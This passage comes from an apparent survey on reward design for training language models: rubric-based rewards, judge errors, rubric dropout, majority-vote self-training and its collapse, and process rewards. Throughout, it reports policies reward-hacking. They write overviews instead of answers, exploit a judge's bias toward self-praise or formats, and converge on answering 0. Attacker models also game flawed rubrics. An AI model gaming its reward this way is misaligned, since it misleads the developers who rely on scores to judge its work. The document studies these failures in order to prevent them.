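| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two benchmarks test whether answers follow detailed instructions, and the other two measure win rates on general requests. On a fifth benchmark, IFEval, the checklist raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while every alternative lowered it. The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because only the checklist differs. The title overstates the results, since the reward model did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

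In the first trials, the policy sometimes engaged in reward hacking by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist. It requires a direct response in a suitable tone, without off-topic material.

### Judges that give too much credit

An answer can earn an undeserved rubric reward when the judge credits it with a criterion it doesn't meet. An answer can also meet every criterion and still be poor, because the rubric omits something important, as those first checklists did. A better judge can correct the first problem but can't be expected to apply criteria that aren't in the rubric.

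Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), used only for evaluation, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% of both.

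With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and computed the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's gains in reward were not real by the panel's standard. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine. With the strong judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

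HealthBench scores, which neither the training judge nor the panel produced, followed the same pattern. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached about 32% and stayed there.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. Answer A in the bicarbonate example shows the calculation but never mentions a lower dose. A judge that credited the last criterion anyway would raise its reward from 0.29 to 0.47.
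- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer had only implied, or a claim that lacked the required reason or qualification.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the errors attributed to the strong judge may be the panel's. GPT-4o-mini did clearly worse, which supports the main contrast.

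### Rubrics that leave out what matters

The strong judge allowed a cleaner test of the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the same model before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it could not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

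The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting. Less than 9% went to correctness that the judge had to verify or to things the answer should avoid. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the others. Answers became 2.8 times as long and included more false claims.

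The panel still had criteria when it judged without the rubric. Its instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal, and no people compared the answers. The instructions are a less likely explanation for the rise in false claims. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one.

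### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

J = r_true + B + ε

J is the score, r_true is the answer's true quality, B is the credit that comes from the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. Noise averages out over many answers, while a bias keeps pushing the policy in one direction. In these terms, reward hacking means that the average B rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls.

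Nobody can observe r_true and B separately in a real judge, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias. One judge scored each answer against the rubric as usual, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific format. The bonus was large, since they counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks, with one bias at a time.

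The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In instruction following, it began to exploit the favoured words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It exploited a feature sooner if the feature had appeared more often in successful answers early in training, because training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it accompanies. Medical training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the added bias raised it to 47.4.

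This method isolates errors made by the judge but not flaws in the rubric. It uses the ordinary rubric score as a proxy for true quality, so anything the rubric omits is missing from both scores.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for misapplied criteria, but it costs more and has to grade every answer in training. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

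*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. A fixed rubric is easy to exploit, because a trick that satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized" earns the same credit at every step. The method drops the same criteria for every answer to a given prompt, so their rewards stay comparable.

Dropout, which ignores some criteria at random, doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it adds noise, most of all when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on one criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being ignored, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either four or zero, so its standard deviation is two, while the second's is one. Yang and colleagues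 suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than the learning of generally better answers, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price, was used to check progress on separate benchmarks. With no criteria ignored, Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked and then fell, averaging 28.2% in medicine and 50.4% in science over steps 400 to 600. With about half the criteria ignored, the averages over the same steps were 30.1% and 57.4%. Ignoring 60% was worse than ignoring none, at least in medicine, where this was tested.

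Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, well above what dropout preserved later. However, developers need the expensive judge, or a substitute such as the measure from Mahmoud and colleagues, to find that peak. Dropout also cannot make up for a requirement missing from the full rubric, because every part of the rubric lacks it too.

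Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring them as a group raises this to 50%, and doing so improved results in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differ made results worse. With one such scheme, POW3R, the late medical score was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, in *Check Your Work*, also weight checklist items by how well they separate answers, but Yang and colleagues did not test that version.

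Another remedy is to have a program check the factual criteria and leave the rest to the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers questions about images, a model copies a value such as a number or a time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that instead. Across 15 benchmarks, models trained this way on three different training sets averaged 77.7 to 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained on the final answer alone.

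The program made the reward somewhat harder to fool. In a test with deliberately misleading answers, the share wrongly given credit fell from 21.2% to 18.0%. For answers that never stated a final result, it fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. Most of the errors remained, partly because the model that extracts the value can also be misled.

Yu and colleagues also changed the sum so that an answer that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, whatever else it gets right. In the bicarbonate example, the risky answer A would get zero. Answer B would too, even though it recommends the right dose, because it fails the criterion for the formula, which the rubric also marks as essential. This stricter rule makes it more important that the rubric's writer judges correctly what is essential.

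### Can a model write a sound rubric?

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested model-written rubrics on 169 questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence for hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that they don't support an exact probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

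The judge correctly applied the rubric as written. The fault was in the rubric, which rewarded a false inference, a worse flaw than an omission.

In the full experiment, eleven models wrote rubrics without any hint that the questions were unanswerable. An attacking model then read each rubric and wrote an answer to score as highly as possible. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer scored at least as well as the honest one and a checking model found that the attacker's answer went beyond the evidence. On 150 questions, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5 was also the attacker and the checking model, which makes its low figure harder to interpret.

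On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had often failed on them, the exploitation rates were 36–98%. Rubrics based on a written statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on these questions. Someone who has already worked out what an honest answer looks like can therefore grade the questions soundly, but a model writing a rubric from the question and documents alone often doesn't work this out. People can miss it too. Qin and colleagues had to correct one of their own statements, about vitamin D and mortality, because it accepted a confident "no" where the evidence was merely insufficient.

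The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how the checking model is set up. When Qin and colleagues changed only that setup, keeping one model's 45 rubrics, the attacks and the scores the same, the exploitation rate came out at 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%. The questions were also designed as traps, and the attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. The results show that capable models write unsound rubrics, but not how often they do so for ordinary prompts.

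A model writes better criteria when it has better information, such as the reference answers that Gunjal and colleagues used. When no reference answer exists, a model can gather evidence first. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model searches in several rounds for facts and common mistakes, then turns them into criteria. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with rubrics that GPT-5 wrote this way for 1,000 tasks scored 73.7 on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. The best comparable model scored 3.8 points lower.

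Mei and colleagues then trained the policy for three rounds on rubrics that it researched and wrote itself. After the first round it was better at expert reasoning but worse at research tasks, and later rounds restored the balance between the two. After the third, it scored higher on expert-reasoning tests than the policy trained on GPT-5's rubrics, with 78.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Those tests have fixed answers, so a lenient rubric could not have inflated the scores. Unlike a model that grades itself on what it already knows, the policy also got new information from its searches.

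## Can a model learn from a majority vote among its own answers?

In majority-vote training, a model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward if it agrees with the most frequent one. The reward requires no person, reference answer or second model. The method also doesn't let the model search for facts it doesn't know, as the policy that Mei and colleagues trained on its own rubrics could.

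Voting was first used to answer questions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so several attempts at a problem can give different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most frequent final answer. On arithmetic problems, this beat a single chain built by always choosing the most likely next word, for all four models tested. Voting helps when correct attempts reach the same answer and wrong attempts reach many different ones. If a model is right only 40% of the time but spreads its errors evenly over a dozen other answers, a vote among 40 attempts will almost always pick the right one.

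Forty attempts take about forty times as much computation as one. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) therefore used the vote to make training data. The researchers had a model answer questions that came without solutions, kept every chain of reasoning that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on those chains. The majority answer served as a pseudo-label, an unconfirmed answer used in training as if it were correct.

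### Voting inside reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, made the vote part of reinforcement learning. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the very questions that will test it, though without their answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes nearly the same procedure. For each question, training goes through four steps:

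1. The model writes 64 answers, and a program extracts the final result from each.
2. The most frequent result becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 answers and rewards each one by comparing it with the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO uses the rewards to update the model.

The reward in the third step is

R(yᵢ) = 1 if the final result of answer yᵢ equals the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.

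The updated model produces the answers for the next vote, so the labels can improve as the model does. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. Some self-play systems also use a vote to label problems that a model has written.

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each of four tests, three in mathematics and one (GPQA) in science. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after:

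| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

After training, the models were more accurate than the original models' majority votes, so they had learned more than to give their original majority answers at the first attempt. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above that of the original model's vote among 16 answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers to the same questions.

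Their explanation starts from AIME 2024, where the first votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have produced. Before training, the model's most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of its attempts, and most of the others were wrong in different ways. A wrong answer correctly gets zero if it differs from the answer the vote picked, even when that answer is also wrong. Suppose ten attempts at a problem give 12 twice and eight other numbers once each, and the right answer, 15, never appears. The vote picks 12, so two attempts are wrongly rewarded and the other eight correctly get zero.

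That 92% makes the method look sounder than it is. In the example, the update reinforces only the two 12s, so the model learns an error even though 80% of the rewards are right. Something else must explain why training on such votes helps.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 45.4 points on the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500 and by 16.8 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model knows too little about the hard problems to learn from its own votes. But before training it had scored lower on the easiest level (25.9%) than on the middle one (36.3%), so many of its failures had little to do with difficulty. Its average answer to the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, in an experiment that cut answers off at 3,072. Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish and present an answer, which a model can learn without correct labels.

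### Would any reward have worked?

As a control for such results, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding answers that matched the majority vote raised the score by 27.1 points, 5.7 more than the coin toss. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a deliberately wrong label raised it by 24.1.

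Random rewards encourage and discourage every answer equally often, so their effects ought to cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits the proportion by which an update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more often than common ones, which strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons in program code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers that did so from about 65% to more than 90%, and accuracy rose too.

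Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random or wrong rewards made its training erratic, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

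*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, adds a third explanation, that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that strong models of other families also gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's choices are. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

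Whatever the mechanism, the effect depends on what the model can already do and on what the prompt brings out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-2 and trained it further with random rewards, using strings of random tokens in place of questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

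These controls weaken the evidence for voting but don't eliminate it. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse, whereas voting raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 by 15 points. A gain on Qwen2.5-Math alone is weak evidence that a reward works.

### What one update does

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how training on majority votes changes a model's answers to a single problem. They start from the RLHF objective, in which β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one.

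With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other. The multiplier is therefore e^(1/β) for the majority answer and 1 for the rest. If the current model gives the majority answer with probability p and serves as the reference, the new probability is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Put differently, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Whether that answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula.

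Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong result, so that p is about 0.625, and let β be 1. The first update raises p to 1.699 / (1.699 + 0.375) = 0.82, and the second raises it to 0.92. If the other three attempts were right, the chance of a right answer has dropped from 37.5% to less than 8%. A smaller β makes this happen faster. With β = 0.1, a single full update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 22,000, which makes it almost certain.

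Repeating the update provably drives the probability of the initial majority answer towards 1, provided that the majority answer stays the same at every step and every update raises its probability. The first condition is likely to hold if each vote includes enough samples. The probability left on other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. Chains of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their relative frequencies, while all others disappear. Concentrating probability on answers the model already favours is called sharpening. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already proved a similar result.

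Real training is slower than the theorem's rate, which assumes full updates. One gradient step covers only part of the distance to the best policy, so p ends up between its old value and p′. The result also relies on measuring each penalty from the current model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the process in the example would stop at 0.82. Using the original model protects little when β is small, however, because even the first full update then brings p close to the theorem's limit.

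### Early success, then collapse

He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority votes and once with true labels. At first, the votes worked at least as well as the true labels on three competition tests. Later, the share of answers that agreed with the majority kept rising while accuracy fell, an example of reward hacking.

To find settings that would prevent this, they then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem, both for voting and for four rewards based on the model's confidence. Nearly every run eventually got worse. A run that combined all the stabilising settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Voting was among the slowest to fail. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low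 entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) led to repetition.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of training by majority vote on science problems, gave the final answer 0 to different questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but then answered 0. It received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

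How soon a model collapses depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, but a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already fine-tuned on reasoning stayed above 80% reward accuracy throughout. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse to predict how much a model will gain from training on true labels. Among seven models, those that lasted longer under voting also gained more from training on true labels. The test used no labels and less than a fifth of the tokens that training on true labels did.

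The researchers also trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. They rewarded low entropy instead of agreement with a majority vote, but the theory predicts that either reward will make the model more confident in the answers it already favors. In 22 cases, training did only that, whether the answer was right or wrong. In the other three, the model's preferred answer changed, twice for the better.

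Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while models trained on their own majority votes. Across three models and two tests, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems before training. They learnt to solve another 0.7% from scratch, while accuracy declined on 21.6%. The declines were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's overall score on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so gains on other problems must have outweighed the losses, and a developer who tracked only the average would miss the decline.

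On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer initially received about 58% of the votes. By the last third of training it received almost none, and accuracy on such problems rarely recovered.

### Small training sets and wrong votes

The collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on. He and colleagues drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems and trained on each for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but reward hacking appeared every time with 512 or more. Repetition cannot be the cause, since the model went through the smallest set 600 times and the set of 512 fewer than 40 times.

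Their explanation is that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and after training on 512 it was about twice that. This helps explain the stable results of Zuo and colleagues, whose test sets ranged from a few dozen to 500 problems. The largest, MATH-500, is close to the size at which hacking appeared, but they made only ten passes through it.

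Training on a small set of problems can also improve a model when nearly all the majority votes are wrong. In one experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 attempts was wrong and accounted for more than 40% of the attempts. Training used votes among eight attempts, so one or two labels were correct by chance in the early steps, but none were correct after 100 steps. The model still improved on two tests outside the training set, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

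Six single-problem runs with the entropy reward gave a similar result. Although training mostly reinforced a wrong answer, the model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. These two may have been unusually easy to correct, because He and colleagues had picked them from the earlier runs, where training on them directly had also corrected them.

Memorisation explains why a small set does little harm. It doesn't explain why wrong labels do good.

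### How errors can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect of training should not be analysed one problem at a time. Each update applies the sum of the adjustments from a whole batch of problems to parameters that all problems share. In their measurements, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

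A wrong label therefore matters mostly through what it adds to the sum. If the errors on 256 problems point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about 16 times as large as a single error. Any component the useful adjustments share grows 256-fold. In a large enough batch, the useful part outweighs the errors however many labels are wrong, unless the errors also share a direction.

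To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that votes and true labels would produce from the same answers. Even two updates based on true labels differ when they come from different problems, and for Qwen3-4B-Base their cosine similarity was 0.606 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The similarity between an update from votes and one from true labels, again on different problems, was 0.600. When they corrected for the random choice of problems, the similarity between vote and true-label updates was 1 within the margin of error for all five models they tested.

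The pattern of the errors mattered far more than their number. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random preserved the direction of the update. In theory, random flips shrink the average update by twice the error rate without changing its direction, so flipping 30% leaves it 40% as long. Flipping the same share systematically, by choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, ruined the direction.

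This also explains how models can become more accurate than their original majority votes. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet an update based on the votes would have raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them, because adjustments from other problems outweighed the wrong labels. On problems outside the training set, wrong majorities became correct about three times as often as they would have from drawing new samples alone.

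Two training runs can diverge even if their updates agree at one point. Training on true labels ended with more accurate majority answers on new problems, while voting mainly made single answers more reliable. The argument also doesn't fully cover the 32 problems with wrong votes. Wilson and colleagues estimate that useful adjustments begin to dominate in batches of roughly 40 to 50 problems, at least for the model they measured, but He and colleagues used batches of 32. Qwen models can improve even when the reward is random, so that particular gain may have little to do with the labels.

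### Why more problems can cause collapse

Using many problems for each update (a large batch) helps errors cancel, but practising on many problems overall (a large training set) leads to collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a theory, also based on shared parameters, of why large training sets have this effect.

Ding's simplified model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of answering + to problem i are

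zᵢ = uᵢ + λ · v

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while all problems share v. A positive zᵢ means the model leans towards +. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for short answers, a certain format or a particular number such as 0.

Voting pushes the model's answer to each problem towards the current majority answer. If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on v cancel. Random sampling soon upsets this balance slightly and shifts v towards, say, +. Problems that lean towards + then push harder and those that lean towards − push less, so v shifts further. The shift keeps reinforcing itself until the problems' favoured answers have probabilities above 79%, beyond which a further shift weakens their push.

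The outcome is a race between the individual problems and the shared parameter. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, so in a large set the individual problems take a long time to make up their minds. The shared parameter collects the pushes from all of them and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With enough problems, v has time to drag every answer to the same side. The critical number of problems is

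N_c ≈ Λ_c / (λ² · ln[F* / F(a)])

The initial confidence a is the size of the starting log-odds, which is the same for every problem. F(a) is the average push that a vote among three samples gives to a problem with that confidence. It equals p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the favoured answer. F* is its maximum, about 0.096. Λ_c is the amount of growth at which collapse begins, about 2.6 in Ding's simulations.

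With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, the favoured answer starts at 62%. F(a) is then 0.0576, the logarithm is 0.514, and N_c is 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 500 problems. A direct fit to simulations with these settings gave 536. Halving the coupling quadruples N_c to about 2,000. With the coupling at 0.1, raising the initial confidence to 1, so that the favoured answer starts at 73%, gives about 4,500. If the favoured answer starts above 79% on every problem, no training set is large enough to cause collapse.

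The first of these numbers happens to be close to the threshold that He and colleagues observed, but it illustrates the theory and was not fitted to their data. The coupling of 0.1 is arbitrary, and Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

Ding tested a small neural network that compares sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse in every run, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was also more common with larger training sets and less confident starting models, as in the experiments of He and colleagues. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The numerical predictions, based on measurements before training, did much worse. They were right about whether most runs would collapse in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network had essentially no predicted risk of collapse, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed, partly for reasons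 Ding could not identify.

The theory also suggests preventing collapse by adding a bonus for varied answers across problems. In the simplified model, this worked without any loss of accuracy. In the neural network, the answers stayed evenly balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another rule unrelated to the task. A developer checking only for identical answers would have missed this failure.

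Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared direction in the errors of real language models at the checkpoints they examined. If Ding is right, a shared error that starts out that small can still take over after enough training. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail when errors accumulate over repeated passes through the same problems.

### What repairs can and cannot fix

A majority vote can be wrong for two reasons. The right answer may be the model's most likely one, but a wrong answer wins by chance in the sample drawn. Or the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong, so a vote that identifies it correctly still gives the wrong result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the first kind of error, sampling error, from the second, systematic error, and prove that more samples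 remove only sampling error.

Suppose a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote among three attempts is wrong 35% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong only about 2% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote among three is wrong 65% of the time and the vote among 101 about 98%. In this second case, extra samples make the label chosen by the vote less accurate, while the strong majority behind it makes it look more trustworthy.

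Most proposed fixes get more information out of the same samples. SCOPE, from *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives an answer more weight if the model was confident at each step of its reasoning. In the paper's example, an answer with two votes beats one with three because the model was more confident in the reasoning behind it. SCOPE also splits the samples into subgroups and holds a separate vote in each, so that several answers can earn a reward. DARE, from *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026), rewards every answer instead of picking a single winner. The reward grows with the answer's share of the samples and with the model's confidence, and rare answers get a bonus if the model was sure of them.

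The third method, Lin and colleagues' TTRL-Guard, tracks how often a problem's majority answer changes. Frequent changes mean that several answers are still competing, so the method reduces the reward and gives a little credit to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If one answer then comes to dominate, the method skips many of the updates on that problem. On Llama-3.2-3B, TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

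| Method | Tested on | Average gain over plain voting |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Four models, four maths tests | 1.8 to 4.4 points |
| DARE | Two models, five tests | 2.0 to 2.6 points |
| TTRL-Guard | Three models, four maths tests | 2.1 to 5.1 points |

Each method's inventors ran these tests, and not every gain appears when another group runs them. When Lin and colleagues tried SCOPE on Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 42.0%, slightly below plain voting at 42.3%. On Llama-3.2-3B, SCOPE did slightly better than their own method.

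*Co-rewarding* (2025) checks the vote against answers to a rephrased version of the question. This can expose an answer that depends on the wording, which repeated sampling of one prompt would never reveal. In its experiments, the accuracy of plain votes fell sharply late in training, while that of votes across both versions stayed stable. But in the SCOPE paper's comparison on Qwen3-8B, Co-rewarding averaged 52.5%, below the 58.2% for plain voting.

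The paper that separates the two kinds of error builds on that analysis with PC-Dr.DPO, a method that addresses only sampling error. It trains on pairs of answers with DPO and changes the model less when the vote is close. It also stores answers on which all samples once agreed, and returns to them if a later vote contradicts them. The paper reports that the method matched or beat the best competitor in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. Of those 24, 18 were outright wins, four were ties, and two were cases where every method collapsed. Both collapses were on AIME 2025, where the untrained models solved less than 1% of the problems.

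Methods based on confidence, subgroups or cautious updates can rescue a right answer that narrowly loses the vote, but they can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and confidently, because nothing in its samples distinguishes that answer from a right one. Identifying it requires information from outside the vote, such as a few true labels or a separate check of the finished answer. He et al. had the model check its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, and saw no collapse.

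## How can a model judge intermediate reasoning steps?

A majority vote compares only final answers, and a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. If a model is rewarded for its final answer after crossing out the sixes, training makes it more likely to use that method again. Training can also discourage sound reasoning, because a solution with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth gets no reward, which makes all ten steps less likely.

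A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so it can show where a solution goes wrong. These step scores also make rewards denser, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. When only the final answer counts, every token before the last has a reward of zero, and the reward doesn't show which of them helped.

### Step labels from people

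The first step labels came from human annotators. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using maths word problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used reward models to pick the best of many sampled solutions. A model trained on step labels picked clearly better solutions than one trained on final answers.

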